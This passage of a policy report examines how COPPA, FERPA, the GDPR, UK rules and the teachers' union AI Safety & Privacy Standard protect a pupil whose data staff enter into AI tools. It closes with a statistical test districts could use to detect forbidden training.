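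The 2025 amendments made the rule much more useful against AI companies. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company may no longer keep a child's information indefinitely, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). It also needs separate consent from a parent before it discloses a child's information to another company, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC specified that disclosure for training or developing AI does not qualify for this exception. The maker of a classroom chatbot may therefore send a child's words to a model company to get a reply, but it needs a parent's separate consent before the model company trains on them.

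Schools can often give the basic consent in the parents' place. FTC staff allow this if the company uses the children's information only for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. The school can then ask to see the information and have it deleted. The FTC had proposed writing this arrangement into the rule but did not do so in 2025, because the Education Department was planning changes to the FERPA regulations that might conflict.

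The class in the earlier example practised reading comprehension with a chatbot until the ban, and its teacher now scans the same kind of answers into her own assistant. While the children typed their answers, COPPA's limits on retention and training applied. Once the teacher scans them, COPPA no longer covers them, because the provider receives them from an adult. Restricting the tool to staff has therefore taken the same children's work outside COPPA.

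Supporters of the bans can fairly reply that COPPA exists to control what companies collect from children, and that a ban does this better than a consent form. Most of what the children would have typed now reaches no company. Losing COPPA's protection matters only for information that staff enter instead, and that protection was already incomplete, since COPPA generally does not apply to nonprofits such as Khan Academy. In Los Angeles, the ban took no protection away from the ten-year-old, because children under 13 could not use the approved tools before it either.

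COPPA could still cover an AI notetaker, because the law treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information. If the girl speaks at the counsellor's meeting, the notetaker collects information from her directly. But the company behind a general notetaker has duties under COPPA only if it actually knows that a child is speaking, and it will rarely know this.

### The UK Children's Code

The Children's Code, issued by Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to access. Services should, for example, use high privacy settings by default and not nudge children into giving more data. A British school that closed its pupils' accounts and let only staff use an assistant could take it outside the code, because children would no longer be likely to access it, just as an American school could take it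 outside COPPA. The code generally leaves out services that a company runs for a school strictly on the school's instructions, so some classroom tools were never covered.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a related duty to the UK's main data protection law. Online services that children are likely to access must take account of children's need for extra protection when they design how they handle data. The duty therefore does not cover a staff-only tool either.

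The girl would lose much less protection in Britain than in the United States. The code adds standards to the UK GDPR, which protects her whether she or her teacher enters her data.

### American laws on pupils' records

FERPA regulates schools that receive federal education money, not technology companies. It defines an education record as one that relates directly to a pupil and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. The behaviour note becomes an education record once the teacher files it. A note she keeps only as a memory aid is not an education record, as long as she shows it to nobody but a substitute. Pasting it into an AI assistant arguably ends this exception, because a company then has it too.

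It is less clear whether the copy on the provider's server is an education record. In *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the Supreme Court held that pupils who marked one another's tests were not creating education records. The Court thought of records as things a school keeps, as in a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database. A school could argue that a forgotten chat is not that kind of record, but the argument would be harder for a district that has a contract and controls the account.

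A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose identifiable information from these records. The school official exception lets schools use AI tools without asking every family, by treating an outside company like a member of staff. The company must do work that the school would otherwise give its own employees, and it may not pass the records on or use them for anything else. The school must directly control how the company uses and keeps them. An approved assistant with a strict contract can meet these conditions. A teacher's personal account almost certainly doesn't, because the school has no control over it.

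The exception also makes the sharing harder to see. Schools must log most disclosures and show parents the log, but they don't have to log disclosures to school officials, so the girl's parents will find no entry for a company that qualifies as a school official. The school must describe in a yearly notice whom it counts as a school official, but that description may be no more specific than "contractors."

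FERPA also requires schools to use reasonable methods to ensure that employees see only records in which they have a legitimate educational interest. If an AI assistant shows a lunch supervisor the counsellor's notes, the school may have broken this rule even if no one outside the school sees them.

FERPA does not apply to information that the school has properly de-identified. Removing the name is not enough if a reasonable person in the school community could still identify the pupil with reasonable certainty from the remaining details. This reasonable person has no personal knowledge of the circumstances, so what the lunch supervisor knows about the medicine and the separation does not count. A school could therefore comply with FERPA even if some of its own staff would recognise the pupil from the note.

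Families cannot sue under FERPA. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), a university employee had told the state's teacher-certification office about an allegation of sexual misconduct against a student. A jury awarded the student $450,000 for the FERPA violation, but the Supreme Court overturned that award because Congress had not given individuals a right they could enforce in court. Parents can complain to the Education Department within 180 days of learning of a breach. The department can withhold a school's funding, though that would be an extreme penalty for pasting one note into an AI tool. It can also bar a company that misuses records from receiving more of them for at least five years.

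State laws fill some of the gaps. New York's Education Law 2-d covers data from pupils' records that a company receives under an agreement with a school, so it applies whether a pupil logs in or a teacher types the data into a prompt. According to New York City Public Schools, each vendor must sign the data agreement, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognised security standards. The law also forbids companies to sell pupils' information or use it commercially. If a breach occurs, a company has seven days to tell the district, which has 60 days to tell the parents.

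The Parent Coalition for Student Privacy argues that practice falls well short of the law. It reports that teachers still assign ordinary commercial AI products whose vendors mine pupils' information to improve them, a commercial use that the law prohibits. When the city's AI working group asked which AI products schools were using, officials refused to name them, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. The state's regulations require districts to publish information about each contract, but it is hard for parents to look up a contract if they don't know which company it is with.

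California's law applies only to services designed and marketed for schools. FTC staff describe it as restricting targeted advertising, profiling and onward disclosure of pupils' information. It covers information that school employees supply, so it covers the note if a Los Angeles teacher pastes it into a school platform, but not if the teacher uses a general chatbot.

### How the GDPR follows the person

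The GDPR gives rights to the data subject, the person whom the information is about. These rights don't depend on her having an account or a contract, or on who enters the data. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, addressed a related case in a letter to the European Commission. The Commission was working out how Google should share search data with its competitors after anonymising the people who had searched. Talus wrote that this anonymisation concerned only those users, and that the GDPR would still apply in full to personal data in the shared material, including the queries. Hiding the teacher's identity would likewise not settle the rights of the girl described in her prompt.

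Suppose the girl goes to school in Eindhoven. The school is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use her data. The provider of an approved assistant is normally a processor, which may act only on the school's documented instructions. If the provider uses the note to improve its own product without such instructions, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal ground. Information about her medicine is health data, which organisations may use only under limited exceptions.

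If the teacher uses a personal chatbot, the school has no such agreement with the provider. The upload may then count as a data breach, which the school must report to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Eindhoven filed this kind of report after its staff uploaded files about residents, who may never have used a chatbot.

The GDPR also requires organisations to notify people whose data they get from someone else. When the girl's parents talk about the boy during the recorded meeting, the school gets information about him from them. It normally has at most a month to tell his family what kind of information it holds, where it came from and who receives it. It can skip this if the family already has the information, or if telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A school may rely on a general notice at enrolment that mentions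 "IT suppliers", and his parents may never realise that this covers a transcript of another family's meeting.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian post office, that people who request their data can generally demand the names of the recipients, not just the categories. In September 2025, it held that a controller's duty to disclose recipients depends on whether the controller itself can identify the people concerned. A school that knows who "Pupil 7" is therefore can't leave a provider out of its privacy notice just because the provider sees only that label.

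A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. An assistant that reads years of allergy forms probably poses such a risk. The assessment must cover the risks to data subjects, including the girl, who would not appear on a list of users. It should therefore help correct the blind spot that Liu and Biczók found in engineers' methods. However, the school does not normally have to publish the assessment, and SURF's assessment of Copilot shows that a serious fault can still occur after a thorough one.

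Notice is much weaker for web pages that a model learned from. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted in July, confirms that companies collecting such pages have to inform the people on them. But a company may not have to tell people individually if doing so is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so the girl's parents are unlikely to get a letter about her swimming result. The EDPB recommends measures such as filtering out certain kinds of data and avoiding websites that clearly object to scraping. A school's website could state such an objection.

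### Whether a trained model still holds personal data

If a company has trained a model on the note, her rights over the model depend on whether the model itself contains personal data. The Irish regulator put the question to the EDPB in 2024. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, it is insignificantly likely both

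- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, and
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

Regulators must assess every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, considering the time and money required and the other information available. Because the test applies to each person, a company cannot pass it by showing that leaks are rare on average.

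Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they were designed to do. The EDPB gives the example of a model meant to answer questions about a particular person using data from its training. A model that a school district fine-tuned on pupils' files so that staff could ask it about a child would fall into this category. A model trained on the same files only to imitate the district's letters would need a case-by-case assessment. Given the experiment in which a name, a few dates, a doctor and a practice drew out patients' medical details, the district would struggle to show that the likelihood of extracting pupils' data was insignificant.

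Restricting the model to staff can help here. According to the opinion, a regulator may reach a different conclusion about an internal model that only employees can use than about one open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods. But regulators also have to consider unintended access and disclosure, and school employees are unusually well equipped to extract a pupil's data because they know her full name, her birthday and who her counsellor is.

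If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR still applies to it. A school that adopts another developer's model should then check that the developer did not use personal data unlawfully to build it, and should check in more detail where the risks are greater. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation, even if the developer broke the law in training it. In both cases, the GDPR covers personal data in any new note that a teacher types into the model. The opinion guides national regulators and does not decide any particular case.

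### Changes under discussion in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, one amendment would have established that data is not necessarily personal even if it could be used to identify someone. A provider holding the note about "Pupil 7" could then have argued more easily that the note was not personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

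The member states rejected that amendment. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their joint position, which keeps the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports other changes that could affect the girl. Organisations would have simpler duties to inform people in some "low risk" situations and more help in handling "unfounded or excessive" requests. With added safeguards, companies could use sensitive data, such as health details, to develop and operate AI. The effect on the girl would depend largely on whether a school's recorded meeting counted as low risk.

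None of this had become law when the Council announced its position, because the European Parliament still had to settle its own. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy.

The EDPB is also revising its advice on when data is anonymous. Its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) was open for comment until 30 October. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* (2026), under the draft, anonymity is judged separately for each recipient, so the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The nameless note would remain personal data for the school, which knows the girl. Whether it was anonymous for the provider would depend on what the provider could reasonably find out, starting with the teacher's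 account.

### What the parents could learn, stop or recover

Suppose the girl's parents suspect that the counsellor's notetaker has sent their conversation to an AI company, or that a teacher has pasted a note about their daughter into an AI tool.

| Law | What they could learn | What they could stop | What they could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Nothing about text that staff entered | Nothing about text that staff entered | Nothing; only the FTC, states and some federal agencies can enforce it |
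| FERPA | The contents of her school records, within 45 days | Little; they can ask the school to correct a mistake but cannot veto sharing with a school official | No damages; a complaint to the Education Department |
| New York's Education Law 2-d | Which contracts share pupils' data, and whether a breach affected her | Commercial use, by complaining | No damages from the district; the state can fine the company |
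| GDPR | A copy of her data, where it came from and who received it, normally within a month | They can object, ask for deletion, and ask the regulator to order a halt | Compensation from the school or company for damage they can prove, including distress |

The Children's Code would not cover the staff tool, so it adds no rights to those in the table. British parents would have much the same rights as those in the last row.

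The GDPR's rights have limits too. A school that relies on its public duties can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons, and it may need to keep a counselling record even if the parents want it deleted. Compensation can be small. In January 2025, under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a man whose IP address a European Commission website had passed to Meta. A family would rarely hire a lawyer over that amount, though a regulator's order could change how a whole school uses its notetaker.

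Requests can also expose family members to one another. FERPA gives its rights to both parents unless a court order or similar document revokes those rights. If the school keeps the notetaker's transcript in the girl's file, her father can read what her mother told the counsellor when he wasn't there.

All these rights work better when a teacher uses the approved notetaker than when she uses a personal account. When parents ask a school in Eindhoven which companies have their daughter's data, the school can list its suppliers and search its own systems, but it cannot list a chatbot that a teacher opened on her phone unless she tells the school.

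## What a contract can guarantee to people who did not sign it

A school can also protect its pupils through its contract with an AI provider. A user list stops a ten-year-old from logging in, while a contract can govern how the provider handles all the data it receives, whether a child typed it, a teacher pasted it or an AI assistant found it in a mailbox. Districts were signing such contracts well before the bans. Northshore School District's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024), for instance, binds Microsoft in that Washington State district.

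The girl does not sign the contract, and her parents may never see it. How much it protects her depends on four things that people often confuse. A promise is a company's statement of what it will do, such as a line on its website about not training on teachers' chats. A duty is something the company must do because a law or contract requires it. Proof is evidence that the company has done it. A remedy is what someone can get if the company has not.

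Public promises have some force, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken one as deception. But a company can usually rewrite its website more easily than it can change a contract. Even a strict contract may do little if nobody can detect and prove a breach, such as a provider training on the behaviour note.

### The AI Safety and Privacy Standard for Schools

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.875 million members, tried to make the industry's promises binding through the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). Microsoft signed the 31-page agreement on 7 September, and Anthropic joined on 10 November. The AFT created the academy, a training centre for teachers in New York, in 2025 through a five-year, $23 million partnership with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

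The companies are therefore partners in the body that is supposed to hold them to the agreement. This is awkward, though the union does not seem to have given in easily. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week in May that the companies had been slow to accept the academy's standards because they would have to change their products.

The Standard's definitions are broad, which helps the girl. "Student Data" is any information directly related to an identifiable student, including disciplinary records, prompts and audio. "Covered Data" adds whatever educators and administrators generate when they use the provider's educational products. If the teacher removes enough detail that nobody could identify the girl, the note is still Covered Data because a teacher wrote it. What her parents say in a meeting is also Covered Data if the school records the meeting with an educational product.

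To count as educational, a product must be designed and marketed primarily for students, educators and administrators, and people must log in to it under an agreement between the school and the provider. The Standard expressly excludes general-purpose office, communication and search products, even if schools license them.

| How the girl's data gets in | Does the Standard apply, once the school has adopted it? |
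|---|---|
| Her teacher pastes the note into Claude for Teachers under a district agreement | Yes |
| Her teacher pastes it into a personal chatbot account | No, because the school has no agreement for that account |
| Her teacher pastes it into the assistant in an ordinary word processor | Probably not |
| The counsellor records the meeting with a general-purpose notetaker | Probably not |
| The secretary's assistant searches the office mailbox | Probably not, if it is a general office assistant |

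The mailbox holds far more about her than the note does, so the Standard may not cover the largest source of data about her. A district could argue that it does, because Microsoft's entries in the Standard's list of security certificates repeatedly mention Microsoft 365, its office suite. Microsoft's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, a two-page summary for educators and families, does not mention the exclusion. A district would benefit from getting a written list of the products.

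The Standard also puts no obligations on schools. It limits what a provider may do with the note but does not stop a teacher from pasting it or forty others. A commentator for the National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado, objected that Anthropic was encouraging teachers to upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance while Weingarten was endorsing the company's work on the Standard. If teachers take the agreement as a reason to upload more, providers will hold more data about the girl, though with better protections.

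### The training ban and its exceptions

The provider may not use Covered Data to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The ban covers de-identified data and synthetic data made from pupils' records, as well as data the provider collected before signing. It also binds companies the provider hires, and it continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. Anthropic's ordinary school terms already bar training on what schools enter, so the Standard mainly widens that rule and makes it permanent.

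The one exception, for safety and security, allows a provider to use Covered Data to detect or prevent harm to users or threats to its products. The listed examples include self-harm, grooming, bullying and child sexual abuse material. The provider may also use the data to improve a specific safety classifier, a program that recognises such content. It must use as little data as it reasonably can and keep it only as long as the purpose requires, but the text sets no fixed time limit.

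This exception, like a provider's flagging software, is most likely to catch a counsellor's notes, so the provider might be allowed to learn from the girl's most sensitive records. If only staff used the tool, her school would have a good objection, because the exception concerns harm to *users* and she isn't one. On a strict reading, the provider would struggle to justify using a note about her own self-harm. It would point to the list of examples, several of which are plainly about children, but the Standard requires a narrow interpretation and puts the burden of justification on the provider.

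Telemetry, meaning technical data about how a product runs, falls outside Covered Data once the provider has de-identified it. The provider may use telemetry to improve its products but not to train generative models or profile anyone. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, warns that de-identified data can still point to a child. For example, one teacher uploads reading exercises for pupils with a type of dyslexia, a pupil's essay describes a family fight on holiday in Maine, and another teacher asks for a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce right after a trip to Maine. Together these could identify the child, the disability and the divorce. But essays and letters are not technical data about a product, so the provider should have to treat all three as Covered Data. The risk would become real if a provider interpreted "operational"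 too broadly and included their contents.

### Deletion, breaches and proof

Schools set their own retention periods, and once a school orders deletion, the provider has up to 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. It must delete backups on a cycle of no more than 180 days. If the teacher's chat is due for deletion on 18 December 2026, the provider could keep the active copy until 16 June 2027. If the backup cycle starts only then, the last copy could survive until 13 December 2027. Under its ordinary terms, Anthropic would normally delete the chat by 17 January 2027. The Standard doesn't reduce any better protection a school already has, so here it is only a slow backstop. It also allows legal holds, so a court order like the one in the New York Times case would still override the school's instruction.

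After a breach, the provider must notify the school within 72 hours of learning about it or reasonably suspecting it. The girl's parents then depend on the school to tell them. The text is inconsistent about how long the duty to report breaches lasts after a contract ends. One clause continues it for as long as the provider can access the data, while another ends it after two years, even if the provider still holds the data. A district can avoid a dispute over which applies by copying only the clause with the longer duty into its own contract.

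The Standard asks for several kinds of proof, and most of it goes to the academy.

| Duty | Proof | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| No training on Covered Data | A yearly statement signed by a senior officer | The academy, if it asks |
| Deletion | Written confirmation | The school, if it asks |
| Breach notice | The notice itself | The school |
| Sound security | Outside auditors' reports and certificates | The academy, if it asks |
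| Proper use of the safety exception | Records of the purpose and the retention period | Reviewers or auditors, on request |

Parents get a public page where the provider lists its certificates, summaries of recent audits and known security incidents. A district that adopts the terms could replace "the academy" with its own name, since it does not have to copy the Standard's wording.

The auditors' certificates cover security, privacy and management. They can show that a company controls who opens its databases, but they are not designed to establish whether a particular model was trained on a particular school's notes. Microsoft does not yet have ISO 42001, the certificate for managing AI, but aims to get it by the end of 2027. The main evidence about training is therefore a statement signed by a company officer. The threat of serious legal trouble over a false statement gives some assurance,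 but the officer may not know what every engineering team has done.

### The "educators only" box

The agreement has a form near the back where the academy and a provider record how the academy will use a product. One option under "Intended Users" is "Educators only". Ticking that box affects only who may log in. The training ban, the deletion rules and the breach notice are the same whichever box the academy ticks.

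The form applies only to the academy, so New York or Los Angeles could not adopt its rule by ticking the box. They could instead use the controls that the Standard requires providers to offer, which let a school switch products on or off by grade, age and use. A staff-only policy is therefore compatible with the Standard. In announcing the Microsoft deal, the AFT described it as building on New York's restrictions. Michael Mulgrew, who leads its New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, supports both the moratorium and the Standard.

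### When a school district is bound

The Standard binds a provider towards a district only once it is part of their agreement. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the protections would reach every district on 1 November, even those that did nothing. The signed text does not support this. It describes protections that a district can request, and Microsoft's summary says districts "can add" them to their agreements from that date without renegotiating. Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, likewise described them as available to districts from 1 November.

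Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms by early December. That is fewer than one in 500 of the roughly 13,000 school districts in the United States. The number will probably grow, since a month is not long for a school board. For now, most children whose schools use Microsoft's tools have whatever protection their district already had.

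Anthropic's agreement appears to work differently. The standard applies automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to the AFT's account in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) also reported that it covers existing agreements. But the text that the National Academy for AI Instruction and Anthropic signed has the same clause as Microsoft's, which makes the protections available "upon request". The announcement may well be accurate, since a company can give customers more than its contract requires. A district should still ask Anthropic to confirm the automatic coverage in writing, because a judge would start from the contract rather than the press release.

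The two signed texts also share their definitions and the opening of the training ban almost word for word. Anthropic's main product for schools easily fits their definition of an educational product because it is built for teachers, but much of what Microsoft sells to schools is ordinary office software, which does not fit easily.

A teacher who signed up for Claude for Teachers individually is in a less certain position, because Anthropic gives verified teachers their own terms, while the Standard's definition requires an agreement with an educational entity. When a district joins, it takes over the accounts that teachers opened with their school email addresses and holds the privacy agreement itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*. The position of the girl's teacher would then be more certain.

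The agreement with Microsoft runs for two years, until September 2028, and both sides must renew it in writing. A provider can also leave on 60 days' notice. A departure matters less to a district that has already adopted the terms, because they are then part of a separate contract. Even if the academy expels a provider for breaking the rules, the provider still owes each district what it agreed with that district. A departure would mainly hurt districts that had not yet asked for the terms.

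### What happens if a provider breaks the terms

A district that has adopted the Standard can end its contract over a serious breach that the provider fails to fix. It can also seek damages, but only as its own agreement and the law allow, so an existing cap on the provider's liability could still apply. The right to end the contract is most useful to a district that has another provider to switch to. A school that runs its email, documents and registers on one company's software will hesitate to leave over a single note. Suppliers can also have considerable power over schools. According to Keierleber, for example, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google's plan to cut off search for schools that refuse its AI features.

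The academy can expel a provider and announce the expulsion publicly, but it must first give the provider a reasonable time to fix the problem and usually five business days to comment on the announcement. It cannot expel a provider that is working diligently on a fix. In urgent cases, including forbidden AI training, the academy or a district can immediately ask a court to order the provider to stop.

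Some commitments are enforceable only by the academy. Microsoft must publish plain-language guides for families, but no third party may enforce that duty or rely on the guides. Microsoft must also pay for an independent study of how its products work for different groups of pupils, and not even a district may enforce that duty.

### The arguments for and against

Weingarten's case rests mainly on the lack of legislation. She argues that federal privacy laws were not written with AI in mind, and that "anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list". She wants the Standard to become law eventually. In *AI Is in the Classroom. Privacy Rules Should Be Too*, Weingarten and Smith (2026) warned in December that time was running out to combine leadership in AI with protection for students.

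Mulgrew's reason is more practical. He told Gioino about parents with two jobs who see a teacher using AI and ask what is happening to their child's data, and he wants the teacher to have an answer. The girl is in the same situation, since it is her teacher who uses the AI.

The companies say they need schools to trust them. Smith told Sparks that the agreement had to "have teeth", including audits and legal enforcement. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic said its work with teachers was possible only if teachers, students and school systems trusted the company. Both companies also benefit commercially from the teachers' union's approval, which is a reason to read the terms closely, though it does not make them weaker.

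Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, praised the unions but criticised the agreement. In Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*, he argued that it relies on schools to carry out and enforce a contract, which they are in no position to do. He would prefer industry-wide rules that state attorneys general and families could enforce, and he worries that politicians will use the deal as an excuse not to legislate. He also thinks the deal avoids the question of whether children should use these products at all.

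Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for New York's moratorium, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" in Keierleber's report. She objected that they fail to address children's learning and wellbeing, which is not a criticism of how well they protect privacy. Amelia Vance, a student privacy lawyer, pointed out to Keierleber that they are far from the industry's first such effort. She had told Education Week (2025), in comments on an earlier pledge on AI education, that she wanted fewer pledges and a federal government that checked whether companies' claims were true.

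Golin's point about enforcement is the most serious for the girl. Microsoft has more lawyers than any district, and a school that lost track of one note would have no reason to sue over it. But the alternative he wants does not exist yet, and a district can sign the contract now. A state could later let families enforce the same terms, so accepting the contract need not delay a law.

### How earlier promises fared

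New York City has checked vendors' promises for years, with mixed results. In 2022, the city's schools disclosed that hackers had accessed Illuminate Education's data on about 820,000 current and former students. The company made grading and attendance software, and city officials accused it of falsely assuring them that required safeguards were in place.

The FTC brought its own case in December 2025. It alleged that the hacker had used the log-in of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, that the breach exposed data on more than 10 million students, and that Illuminate had taken nearly two years to tell some districts. The order required the company to delete data it didn't need and to improve its security. A 72-hour deadline for notice would have given those districts a clear breach of contract to complain about, but it would not have closed the former employee's account.

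In April 2026 the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy complained that the city had added no privacy safeguards for AI to its vendor review, even though the chancellor's AI working group had recommended strengthening that review. Members of that group and of the data privacy group could not comment on the city's AI guidance before it came out. The coalition is a campaigning organisation and was arguing for a two-year moratorium at the time, but its criticism fits what happened with Illuminate, where the city relied on a vendor's assurance that it had not verified.

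A remedy can come too late, as it did with the classroom platform Edmodo. The FTC alleged in 2023 that Edmodo had used children's data for advertising without proper consent and had left schools to handle compliance with children's privacy law. The company had already closed its American service when it settled, and the government suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not pay.

The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called "Ed" for pupils and parents in March 2024, under a contract worth up to $6 million with a startup called AllHere. Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff and the district had switched the chatbot off. A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 that the system had put pupils' personal details into prompts that did not need them, shared them with outside companies and processed them on servers overseas, against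 the district's rules. AllHere later went bankrupt, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, a case separate from the engineer's complaints about data.

The Standard would prohibit most of what the engineer described. It lets providers use only the data a product strictly needs and store it only in North America or the European Union. But the district already had rules on such things, and the public learned of the alleged violations from an insider. Microsoft is unlikely to collapse financially as AllHere did, but schools also buy from small companies that pay to use a large company's model, and a contract with one of them offers little protection if the company runs out of money.

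### Could the girl sue?

Contract law normally lets only the parties to a contract enforce it. The main exception is an intended third-party beneficiary, someone the parties meant to benefit and give rights to. For example, a person named to receive the money from a life insurance policy can claim it without having signed anything. Someone who gains only incidentally, such as a café owner who gets more customers when the council hires a firm to repair the square, cannot sue the firm for bad work.

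The girl's lawyer would find decent support in the Standard. Its stated purpose is that children come first, its motto is "When in doubt, protect the student", and it says that Covered Data belongs to the school "and its students". It also bars outsiders from enforcing two particular commitments. A lawyer could argue that the drafters could have done the same for the training ban and chose not to.

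The provider's lawyer would answer that the remedies section gives rights to the academy, the AFT and schools, and doesn't list children or parents among those who can enforce the terms. One clause covers lawsuits by a school's "end users", but only to determine who pays if one sues the academy or the union. The girl isn't an end user, because her school's tool is staff-only.

Courts in New York and California would probably side with the provider. New York's highest court held in *Fourth Ocean Putnam Corp. v. Interstate Wrecking Co.* (1985) that an outsider could sue only if nobody else could recover for the breach, or if the contract's language clearly showed an intention to let the outsider enforce it. Here the school district can sue for itself, and the agreement's language does not clearly show that intention. California's test is looser. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee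 tried to sue her employer's payroll company, claiming that its mistakes had left her underpaid. The state's Supreme Court refused to let her, partly because the contract was mainly meant to help the employer run its payroll, and partly because the employer could enforce it. The girl would have a stronger argument about the contract's purpose, since a student privacy agreement has little point except to protect students, but the district's ability to sue would still count against her.

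She would also have to show what she had lost. A family suffers when its neighbours read about a separation, but a court may find it hard to put a figure on the harm. If a model was trained on the note and nobody ever saw the result, there may be no damages to award.

A district could remove most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence to the contract that names pupils and their parents as intended beneficiaries who may enforce the deletion and training rules. Providers might resist, because many more people could then sue them. Still, large American technology companies accept similar terms in Europe. The European Commission's 2021 standard contract clauses for sending personal data abroad let the people whose data is sent enforce most of the clauses directly, even though they never sign. The Standard allows districts to ask for more than it contains, so it does not prevent an American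 school from requesting such a sentence.

### How anyone would detect forbidden training

A lawsuit about training needs evidence that the training happened, but the provider has the records and the girl's parents cannot see them. An employee might speak up, as the AllHere engineer did. A court might also order the company to produce documents, but a judge will usually want some grounds for suspicion first.

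A district could look for grounds by testing the model. Testing for one real note is nearly hopeless, since the attacks that Wei and colleagues tried ranked single mentions correctly only 52% to 57% of the time. Many faint traces can add up, though, so staff could write 2,000 similar notes about invented children, paste a random 1,000 into the assistant once each, and keep the rest on paper. When the provider releases its next model, the district could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two groups.

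If the ranking score for a single note is 55%, the groups differ by about 0.18 standard deviations, assuming bell-shaped scores. To have a 95% chance of noticing this, with a 1% risk of a false alarm, the district needs this many notes in each group:

*n* ≈ 2 × ((2.33 + 1.64) ÷ 0.18)² ≈ 1,000

At a score of 57%, about 500 would be enough, and at 52% it would take more than 6,000. Los Angeles has enough teachers to reach any of these numbers in an afternoon. The actual number could be higher or lower, depending on how much other text the model trained on and how late in training the company used the notes.

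The test needs the model's probabilities for each word, which an ordinary classroom assistant does not show, so the provider would have to supply them. The Standard doesn't require this, but a district could ask for it as an extra term. A provider that keeps its promises would risk little by agreeing, apart from a false alarm. A clean result would make wholesale training less likely, but the company could still have used a few conversations. The test also wouldn't detect whether the company had used counsellors' notes to improve a safety classifier, because a school usually can't query one.
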